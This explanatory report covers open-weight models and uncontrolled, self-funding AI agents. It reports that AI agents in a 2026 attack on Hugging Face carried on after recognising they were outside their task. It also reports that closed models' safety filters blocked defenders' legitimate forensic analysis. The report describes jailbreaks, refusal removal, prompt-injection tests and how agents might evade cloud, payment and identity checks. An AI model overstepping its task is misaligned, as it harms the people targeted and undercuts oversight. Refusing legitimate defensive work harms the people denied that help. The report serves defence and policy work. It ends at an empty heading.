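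Staged access works best if early users never receive the weights. In 2023, Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them on the message board 4chan.

### How often GLM models refuse

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on dangerous tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology useful for both medicine and weapons) and compared it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, The Next Web reported. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the two closed models in ability, although Opus 4.7's refusals must have left its hacking comparison with GLM-5.2 incomplete.

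CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, found that the model refused most of 30 requests for hacking help that clearly stated a malicious purpose, even when researchers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The researchers also gave it ten tasks in which an agent builds an attack on the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. These tasks did not state a criminal purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them.

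The different wording probably explains most of the difference. It also makes the ten tasks more relevant to agents with economic goals, because an agent looking for money is unlikely to describe its next step to itself as a crime. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents often recognised that they were outside their task and carried on.

CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results don't reflect any filters on Z.ai's service. It also left the model's trained refusals in place. Since people can train refusals away, CAISI treats the results as a minimum for how easily someone could misuse the model.

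More encouragingly, none of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried ever hijacked GLM-5.2. The attacks hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the agent had to read. The model also withstood more of CAISI's own attacks than other open-weight models did, but fewer than closed American models did. Resistance to hijacking should survive publication better than refusals do, because operators also want it. For example, a shop owner doesn't want a customer's email to take control of the shop's agent.

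Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the simulated test. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, but the finding is in line with SaferAI's result for the previous version of GLM.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

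Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves its knowledge intact. A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing documents on dangerous subjects from the training text before training begins. The developer usually finds these documents by searching for keywords, then having a second AI model read the matches. If someone later strips out the refusals, the model contains less dangerous knowledge for them to exploit.

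In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The filtering did not measurably harm other abilities.

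But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers gave it to them, and an agent with a search engine can look up what was filtered out of its training data. Filtering is most useful when the information is hard to find, or when using it takes an understanding that a few documents can't provide. The experiment used small models. The method also can't be applied to weights that are already public.

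Tamper-resistant training has a similar aim but starts with a model that already has the knowledge. The developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to retrain the model for harmful use, then adjusts the weights so that the attempt fails. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that a model trained this way withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack, such as a different random starting point, could defeat defences of this kind. A developer has to anticipate every method of retraining, because an attacker can keep trying in private until one works.

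### Why earning and planning are harder to remove

Biology is a good subject for filtering because the relevant documents are a small part of the training text and few paying users need the information in them. A model that has never read about a particular virus can still write software and answer customers' questions.

The skills an uncontrolled agent would need are not confined to any particular set of training documents. To copy itself to a rented server, an agent has to open an account, transfer files, install software and work out why an installation failed, all of which web developers do every week. To stay solvent, it has to compare prices, write persuasive emails and keep track of its money, and the phone shop's owner wants an agent that can do the same things. Removing these skills would make a model much less useful to paying customers.

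Hacking lies in between. A developer could remove instructions for particular attacks, but much of the skill is understanding how programs go wrong, which a good programmer also needs. Developers also have a commercial incentive to keep that skill. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

General skills are also easier to add later. In early 2025, researchers published a set of 1,000 worked examples that could teach an ordinary language model to reason at length before answering. If a developer left long-term planning out of a model, someone else might add it within weeks, using examples from a stronger model.

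Filtering a model's training data could make an uncontrolled agent less dangerous, for instance by removing information on how to make a pathogen. It would do little to stop the agent from earning money, renting servers or copying itself.

### Does anyone have a plan?

A forum post in early 2025 argued that there was no workable plan for preventing loss of control in open-weight models. Its author had asked researchers about this the previous summer and found most of them much more worried about AI companies. They reasoned that closed models would stay ahead, so the companies would encounter dangerous behaviour first and could warn everyone before an open-weight model caught up.

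The author thought this could fail at every step. A company might keep quiet about a serious warning sign. If it did speak up, it might be ignored, because researchers had not agreed on what counts as one. Other developers might go on publishing weights, and a single capable open-weight model creates most of the risk. Governments had not committed to stepping in. The author opposed a ban at the time and doubted that one would work, because it would have to be worldwide and take effect within the capability lag. It would also have to deal with people who already had copies, and laws against pirated films have not stopped people from sharing them.

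The case of Mythos Preview supports much of this argument. Anthropic warned the public about the model's hacking skills, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a few months later, and no government stopped it. The warning still had some value, because by then Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for defenders, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

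Some replies to the post challenged its emphasis. A researcher who develops methods for controlling AI answered that such methods are naturally designed for developers who want to use them. The researcher argued that it would still help if the most powerful developers controlled their own models, because those models could defend against uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but the researcher accepts that uncontrolled models will exist.

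Another commenter thought that a lack of computing power would limit weaker groups even if they had the weights. This argument applies more to large populations of agents than to a single request for weapon instructions, which takes very little computing. It also applies more to a model the size of Kimi K3 than to one that fits on a single GPU.

In the most useful exchange, one commenter proposed that developers should stop publishing models before they became fully capable of replicating and adapting on their own. A second commenter replied that a model's abilities at release are the wrong thing to measure, because people can bring out new ones later. Meta published its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, when nobody outside a few laboratories knew how to turn it into a reasoning model. Seven months later, people could do it cheaply. The second commenter preferred to limit the computing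 used in training, which doesn't change after release.

A limit on training compute weakens over time, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. But the objection to testing only at release is serious. The developer of a closed model can retest it when a new technique appears and restrict it if necessary, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to estimate before release what every future user might add.

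### Judging a release by what is already public

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways to test for misuse before release: automated tests, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and trials that compare people with and without access to the model. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because most other safeguards disappear after release. To be realistic, testing should include copies of the model whose refusals the testers have removed.

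Developers also need a standard for deciding whether the results are acceptable. One approach is to consider how much a model adds to the risk from models that people can already download. In November 2026, the developer of Beam rated the model's hacking risk as "Limited", partly because its skills were in line with those of comparable open-weight models (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The assessment also found that Beam was less capable at hacking than the leading open-weight models.

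This is sensible for a single release, since withholding Beam would do little to stop a criminal who can download a better model. It works less well as a rule for all developers. If they may publish any model that scores no more than three points above the best public one, ten releases in a row could raise the public level by thirty points without anyone having decided that this was safe. The first developer to publish a model with a dangerous ability also makes it easier for the rest to justify doing the same.

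### The case for publishing weights

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, responded to Kimi K3's release in July 2026 with a letter asking the US government not to limit open weights. Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, encourage competition and give people more control over technology they rely on. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or applications that benefit from cheap models, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

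One clear benefit of publishing weights is that outsiders can examine the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it without needing Z.ai's help, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no access to the OpenAI research model that carried out most of it. The training data and methods can stay secret even when the weights are published, but researchers can repeat each other's tests on a model that doesn't change.

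Open-weight models can help defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. It tried closed models first, but the requests included large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

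This also kept the stolen passwords and the attackers' data inside the company. A hospital or law firm might want the same privacy for its ordinary work. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

Developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing. That helps less in an emergency if the victim hasn't already been approved. Keeping weights closed would not have prevented this attack, because closed models carried it out while their developer was testing them without the usual safeguards.

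Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has argued that systems that stop one attack can help to stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos called this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. Both can be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can run a large model during a crisis and most hospitals don't. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, so it has an interest in the outcome of this debate.

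### The law on releases in late 2026

No major government had a general ban on publishing the weights of capable models in late 2026. The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating their release. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork required for other general-purpose models, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has it. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

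That threshold can miss capable models. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took a little over half the threshold amount of computing. The European Commission can add a model to the category on other grounds. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but this would not remove the copies on people's computers.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, about 17 times the estimated number for Kimi K2.5, and its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't exempt open-weight models, but it is mainly a transparency law and doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

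Federal policy is looser. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, but The Next Web reported that, when SaferAI's results came out, it did not yet cover open-source models, whose release nobody can reverse. CAISI's tests of Chinese models came after the weights were public, so they could inform defenders but could not affect the decision to publish. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described legislation as largely stalled at the end of November. The Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have called for a bill, but the White House may resist it.

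China's position matters most for the current leading open-weight models. Xi Jinping has supported open weights while also stressing "human control" over AI. Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web, says Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It did delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which suggests that Chinese developers can be cautious even when no rule requires it, although the delay was short.

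### Would the American proposals bind open-weight developers?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for dangers including loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier.

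All five could apply to an open-weight developer, because they concern what happens before a release. An evaluator inside the company could notice a dangerous ability during training, while the company could still keep the weights private. Whether the five would apply in practice depends on which companies the law covers.

A detailed proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June indicates the likely coverage. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It makes no exception for open weights, so it would cover a company as large as Amazon if its model took enough computing to train.

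Z.ai might not be covered. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and says that this has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, Z.ai would earn about $210 million in 2026 and $420 million in 2027, and would not pass $500 million until 2028, though its research spending could mean it is covered sooner. Even at its current size, Z.ai has already published a model that can build complete cyberattacks. Anthropic recognises the problem and suggests that a threshold based on capability may make sense later.

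Some of the proposed penalties also depend on the model being closed. In extreme cases, a government agency could require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. The agency could still fine the developer or forbid it to release further models, but both penalties would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company with little business in the United States.

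Amodei does not want to ban open-weight models, and has called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes him arguing that an American ban on using Chinese models would miss its target because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Critics accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei denies this, but Anthropic would benefit from some of the measures it supports, such as a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

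*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is not binding. Willison counted 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If those tools included a reliable way to check how much computing a developer was using for training, countries could agree on limits that covered both open and closed models. China would have to take part, and Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

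Limits that applied only to American companies could shorten the capability lag. If closed developers paused for three months while open-weight developers kept up their pace, a four-month lag would shrink to one month. It would probably shrink by less in practice, because open-weight developers learn from closed developers' advances and from closed models' answers, and a pause would give them less to learn from.

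## Can cloud, payment and identity checks contain agents?

An agent that runs a downloaded model still needs a computer, money to pay for it and accounts with the websites where it works. Cloud companies, banks and marketplaces provide these, and they can refuse a customer without knowing who made the customer's model. A service is a chokepoint if agents need it and a few identifiable firms or authorities can withhold it.

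Most proposals for an AI "kill switch" apply to the model's developer rather than the company hosting it. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency. But Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, cannot shut down a copy running on a server someone else has rented, while the company that owns the server can.

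### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks have to find out who their customers are, a duty called "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. For customers above a set amount of computing power, the company would identify each customer and its ultimate owners, keep records, and report any that matched a high-risk profile. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which the company adds up the hours each customer uses its chips, without looking at the customer's data or code.

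These checks would stop an agent from renting a large server with no responsible person on record, and would give the hosting company someone to contact when an agent misbehaves. If the company also asked customers to confirm each year that someone was still responsible, it would find agents whose owners had gone bankrupt.

Governments have adopted little of this. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. The aim was to stop Chinese and Russian hackers from hiding behind rented American servers, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. The legal database AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

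American export controls have gone further, but for a different purpose. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, until November 2026, the controls did not stop data centres from renting computing power to customers in countries where selling the chips required a licence. Licence conditions published in January in the Federal Register (2026) had already required some buyers of chips exported to China to screen remote users.

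The November rule restricting remote access applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Even Kimi K3 could run on 18 chips with that rating, or about 2 percent of the threshold. The rule may slow the training of new models, but it was not designed to find agents.

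A much lower threshold would cover more agents, but also a great many ordinary businesses. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider customer checks incompatible with privacy rules. It also says harmful activity might not always stand out from a customer's pattern of computing use. Cloud companies' records don't cover people's own computers, and nobody combines different companies' records.

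### Tying an agent to a responsible person

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose identifying the agent as well as the customer. Their first step, identity binding, verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent. They compare this to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing everyone the driver's name. An agent can also carry certificates stating facts such as which tools it can use or how often a person reviews its work.

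An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running agent, and it can include these certificates and a link to the owner. If the agent starts others, their IDs can point back to its own. If one of a thousand agents in a phone business lied about batteries, a marketplace could suspend that agent alone, or all thousand if the fault was in their shared instructions.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that ties an agent's ID to the operator's biometric data and to the exact program the agent runs. Someone who replaced the program could not keep using the ID. An agent that rewrote its own code would presumably need a new ID, which would give a person a chance to review the changes.

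Websites and businesses would have to enforce all this, because an ID has no effect unless someone checks it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organisations admit only registered agents, and argues that each organisation that does so puts pressure on its trading partners to register theirs. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting agents to a separate "agent channel" that is faster and easier for them to use than pages built for people. A website could require an ID to use the channel, and could close it during an outbreak of an AI worm while people kept using the ordinary site. Chan and colleagues warn that there might not be much time to set up such channels, because agents would need them less once they could use ordinary pages well.

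By late 2026, firms were working on a more basic problem, which Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes. Many people use the same company's agents, so a website can see which company a request comes from but not which customer is behind it. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets a website act against one account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. A coalition whose members have not been named is taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Blocking one account is useful, but it does not tell the website who is legally responsible.

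Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. The study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Agent certificates could have the same problem if issuers compete for customers by doing few checks.

Identity checks reduce anonymity, which can endanger whistleblowers and people hiding from someone who threatens them. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name of an agent's owner and release it only for good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

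### Tracing an agent that carries no identifier

Hugging Face could see the attack on its servers in July 2026, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) uses this case to show that the evidence is often split between the victim, who sees what an agent does, and the company hosting its model, which knows which account is paying.

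One proposed method traces an agent to its account at the company hosting its model. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a reply to its email. When the agent passes the message to its model, the code appears in the hosting company's records. The investigator gives the company the code and the approximate time, and the company looks for the matching account. In tests with operators who were not trying to hide, this worked almost perfectly.

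The method doesn't require every agent to register, and it works for open-weight models that a company hosts for paying customers, but the hosting company must keep records and cooperate. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, since no outside company has a record of what those agents read.

### AP2 and x402

Card payments are designed on the assumption that a person clicks "buy". Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to show that a user authorized an agent to make a purchase and to help settle who is accountable if something goes wrong.

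AP2 does this with "mandates", digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers the purchase, while a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. Each has an open stage, which can set limits in advance, and a closed stage for a specific transaction. For instance, the phone shop's owner could sign an open mandate for refurbished phones at no more than $150 each. AP2's specification requires ordinary fixed code, rather than an AI model, to check the mandates. If the agent tried to pay $400, the code would reject the payment whatever reasons the agent gave.

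That would catch an agent that exceeded its authority and record who had granted the authority. It would miss an agent that kept within its budget but lied to customers about the batteries. An operator could also sign a mandate so broad that it hardly limited the agent.

PPC Land reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, has formed a working group on agent payments chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, and that Google has contributed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, argues that without a common standard each company will build its own incompatible system.

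The crypto exchange Coinbase designed x402 for small payments between programs. When a program asks for a paid service, the server replies with a price. The program then sends a signed cryptocurrency payment and gets the service, without needing a card or an account. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports about 138.5 million payments on one blockchain, Base, by the end of September 2026. That figure doesn't show how many agents made the payments or how many of those agents had an attentive owner. The payments company Block joined the foundation behind x402 in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026).

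A payment through x402 doesn't have to identify anyone, but a seller could still ask for identification. PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026) reports that Circle and Proof planned to demonstrate identity and payment protocols working together. Even if the protocols work together, sellers would need a reason to turn away customers who don't identify themselves.

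Some people want to remove these checks. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, regards agents' dependence on human bank accounts and identities as a defect, and proposes that agents hold their own money and issue their own identities. Xu argues, among other things, that the 30 cents or so that card processors charge per payment is far too much for an agent buying a tenth of a cent's worth of computing. This is a good argument for lower fees, but lower fees don't require payments to be anonymous.

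### Freezing an agent's money

A bank can freeze an account when a court orders it to. Stablecoin issuers can usually do something similar by blocking the tokens in a particular wallet. Stablecoins are digital tokens that the issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount, such as one dollar. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires issuers to be able to obey orders to freeze or seize them. In October 2026 the OCC, a US bank regulator, completed its rules for the issuers it supervises, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Framework as January Compliance Date Approaches* (2026).

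Freezing would work well against an agent that relied on savings. Automaton's agents pay for their servers in dollar-linked tokens, so the issuer could freeze an agent's tokens even if the hosting company did nothing, and the agent would stop when its prepaid hosting ran out. But Bitcoin has no issuer, and Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the underlying protocol. Against an agent that held Bitcoin, the authorities would have to act through the businesses that accept its coins or exchange them for ordinary money.

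In every case, someone has to work out which wallet belongs to the agent and persuade a court or an issuer to act. Banks may soon have to look for agents themselves. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that regulators were asking banks about their use of agents and Chinese-built models. Such questions sometimes lead to rules, but there were no rules yet on uncontrolled agents.

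### Proof that a user is human

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, but Chan and colleagues cite several studies that found them unreliable. A stronger approach is a credential showing that a real person is behind an account, possibly without revealing who. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that cloud companies, financial services and work platforms such as Upwork could require either proof of humanity or customer checks. These requirements could cut off both the income and the server of an agent that relied on freelance work.

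Such proof is most useful where each person should count once. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and using fake accounts to stream it. A limit of one account per person would have made that fraud much harder.

Proof of humanity is less useful where agents are welcome. A wholesaler that admitted only people would turn away the phone shop's buying agent, which is a good customer. The wholesaler needs to know who will pay if something goes wrong. Proof of humanity also doesn't show that anyone is monitoring the agent, and the ticket seller who stopped reading reports would pass the check every time.

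### A hundred agents among ten million machines

Cloud companies could also search for uncontrolled agents among their existing customers, but such agents would probably be rare. Suppose they run on 100 of 10 million rented machines. A detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of all other machines:

real cases flagged = 100 × 0.9 = 90

innocent machines flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

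Fewer than one in a hundred flagged machines has an uncontrolled agent on it, so a company that switched off every flagged machine would cut off about 111 agent-free machines for every agent it stopped. The detector correctly clears 99.9 percent of agent-free machines, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber real cases.

Now suppose the company runs a second check on the flagged machines. It is just as accurate, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the first detector's:

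real cases left = 90 × 0.9 = 81

innocent machines left = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

About 89 percent of the remaining machines have an uncontrolled agent. The second check misses nine more agents, so 19 of the 100 escape both.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Each check that flags a machine multiplies the odds that it is a real case by the rate of correct alarms divided by the rate of false alarms, here 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to about 1 to 111 after one check and about 8 to 1 after two.

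This depends heavily on the two checks making independent errors. If both react to heavy traffic at night, they will tend to flag the same innocent businesses. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 innocent machines would remain alongside the 81 correctly flagged ones, and fewer than 2 percent of the flags would be correct.

Customer records could provide a more independent check, because they contain different information from a machine's traffic. The hosting company could ask the owners of all 10,090 flagged machines to confirm that they know what is running. If this check picked out 80 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the innocent ones, 72 real cases and 500 innocent ones would remain, so only about one in eight would be real. That is too few to justify switching machines off automatically, but people could investigate all 572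 cases.

### How much depends on the hardware

Cloud, payment and identity checks are strongest when a model needs a data centre. To run its own copy of Kimi K3, an agent would need to rent a server for about $26,000 a month. Relatively few companies rent out such servers, and those that do can check each customer carefully. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says that shutting down a system is fairly straightforward if it is confined to data centres, and much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

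| Where the model runs | Who can most easily stop the computer | What a customer check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Many rented data-centre GPUs | One of relatively few hosting companies | Who rents an expensive server |
| One rented GPU | One of many hosting companies | Who rents it, if small customers are checked |
| One GPU the operator owns | The operator, or the authorities if they can find it | Nothing, because nobody rents it |
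| A hijacked machine | The machine's owner, after noticing | The name of the victim |

A model that fits on one GPU can run at home, where no hosting company checks who is using it. If an agent runs on a hijacked machine, even a properly done customer check may not help, because the customer is a real business that doesn't know about the agent. Better security on the machine would help more in that case.

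Checks on payments and accounts don't depend on the size of the model. An agent with an economic goal has to find customers and receive their money, even if its computing is free, so a marketplace or payment company may still be able to stop it from trading. These checks would hardly affect a worm that only spreads, because it needs no customers. If small models keep catching up with large ones, cloud companies' checks will cover a smaller share of capable agents, and containment will depend more on marketplaces and payment companies.

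### Who is responsible when no operator can be found?

Courts generally hold people or companies responsible for what software does. In a 2025 Florida case cited by Qu and colleagues, a judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers to proceed after a teenager's suicide. But *AI Identity*, a review from April 2026, found that no country had a liability framework designed for autonomous agents. Existing law may be enough when the victim can find the operator, but it helps much less when an agent has changed its own methods and started other agents, and the person who launched it has disappeared.

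One answer is to hold liable anyone who launched the agent or knowingly profits from it. The first self-funding agents will probably share their earnings with a developer, and investigators could trace those payments to a person. Tracing would not work for an agent that kept all its earnings, or for one released as an experiment by somebody who never took money.

A marketplace could also require insurance or a bond before admitting an agent. A bond is a deposit that someone posts to pay for any harm the agent does. In the earlier phone shop example, the regulator had to catch 30 percent of lies instead of 12 percent because the shop had only $2,000 to pay a $5,000 fine. A $3,000 bond would bring this back to 12 percent, because the regulator could then collect the whole fine.

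A bond also makes copying agents expensive. If every agent needed its own, starting a thousand agents would tie up $3 million. Insurers would have a financial reason to ask how an agent was supervised. But small honest businesses would have to pay too, and an agent could avoid the bond by never using a marketplace that required one.

Qu and colleagues also discuss giving agents a limited form of legal personality, like that of a company, without granting them human rights. People could then sue the agent itself, and a court could fine it, restrain it or require it to carry insurance. This would give victims something to claim against when no person could be found.

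People could use agents' legal personhood to avoid liability. Suppose an operator sets up fifty agents as separate legal persons, withdraws their profits every evening and leaves $200 in each account. A customer who lost $10,000 to one of them could recover only $200. Qu and colleagues recognise this risk and propose that courts be able to seize an agent's funds, while people who materially enabled or benefited from it also remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards.

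With that condition, legal personality adds fairly little. A victim can sue the person behind the agent if that person can be found. If not, American courts can already seize property whose owner never appears, through cases brought against the property itself. A law that made it easier to seize an ownerless agent's wallet and compensate its victims would achieve much of what legal personality would, with less risk of creating a liability shield.

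### Fewer agents, or none?

Qu and colleagues argue that centralised control by cloud companies, platforms and governments can affect how common these agents are but cannot eliminate them. An agent can spread across several providers and countries, and a cryptocurrency wallet makes it less dependent on any one institution. They also argue that liability will not deter people who launch agents out of malice or ideology, or who expect never to be identified.

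The claim is hard to dispute if taken literally, because no set of checks will find every agent on a privately owned computer. But an agent that uses several providers still depends on them, and each one can refuse it. Its wallet is also useful only if somebody accepts the money in it. The argument is stronger for a single agent with modest needs than for a large population that has to keep renting servers.

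It also fits awkwardly with Qu and colleagues' own condition for persistence, that agents make copies faster than people remove them. Checks that raise the takedown rate above the copying rate would shrink a population until it died out, so reducing prevalence far enough would end existence, at least until someone releases another agent.

New releases are the best reason to accept a weaker version of the claim. Suppose people release five uncontrolled agents a month, and the agents don't copy themselves. On average, the number running at any time is

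agents released per month × average lifetime in months

If each agent lasts six months, about 30 are running at any time. If better checks cut that lifespan to two weeks, the average falls to two or three. It stays above zero as long as people keep releasing agents, but each one has far less time to save money or do damage.

This also means the checks have to stay in place. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that if authorities cut off the infrastructure an AI system depends on and then restore it without removing the system, they will face the same problem again. Gruetzemacher also considers international coordination essential when a system runs in several countries. By late 2026, governments had not agreed on whether cloud companies should verify their customers' identities.

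There is also little evidence yet on how well such checks would work against self-funding agents. Most of Spore.fun's agents stopped running because their business failed, and Automaton's agents rented servers without identity checks. So far, the difficulty of making money has restrained these agents more than any check has.

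## Can detection and defence keep pace?

An agent running on a hijacked machine or private hardware never has to pass a cloud company's customer check. Defenders can still patch the machines it might break into and monitor the rest for it, but both take time. They have some months before a new hacking ability becomes public. After that, they may have only days to install each patch a software company publishes, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw is.

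### The adaptation buffer

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes an "adaptation buffer", the limited time before models anyone can obtain catch up with frontier models. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. Toner accepts that trying to stop models from spreading would be draconian and probably futile, but criticises supporters of open models who end the argument there, because the danger remains.

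For any one ability, the buffer is long enough if

a + f + i ≤ L

where L is the capability lag, a is the time before defenders can use a model with the new ability, f is the time they need to find and repair the flaws it exposes, and i is the time users take to install the repairs. Suppose the lag is 150 days, defenders wait 30 days for access, and finding and repairing the flaws takes 60. Users then have 60 days to install the repairs. If firms install updates once a quarter, about a third of them will still be vulnerable when the open-weight model comes out.

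The best real example ran from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, or 30 a month.

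Access to a better model was only part of the reason. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that AI-written bug reports had until recently been mostly a nuisance, because they were easy to produce and slow to check. Mozilla also had to learn how to direct the models and filter out their false reports. A small software project with no security staff would probably benefit less from the same head start.

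Installing the fixes takes longer still. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), security teams often have to test an update in case it crashes their systems, and many updates require downtime. Large software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). An organisation that postpones one such update therefore leaves hundreds of flaws open after attackers have had a chance to study the fixes. When a cheaper version of GLM-5.3 came out in September, the blogger jyn wrote in *a year to fix security* that the programmes giving defenders early access were running out of time, and that deploying fixes was the hard part that remained.

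Distillation shortens the buffer by helping open-weight developers catch up sooner. Developers of closed models can also waste it when they finish a model months before releasing it and don't disclose its capabilities during that time.

### Firefox and the patch gap

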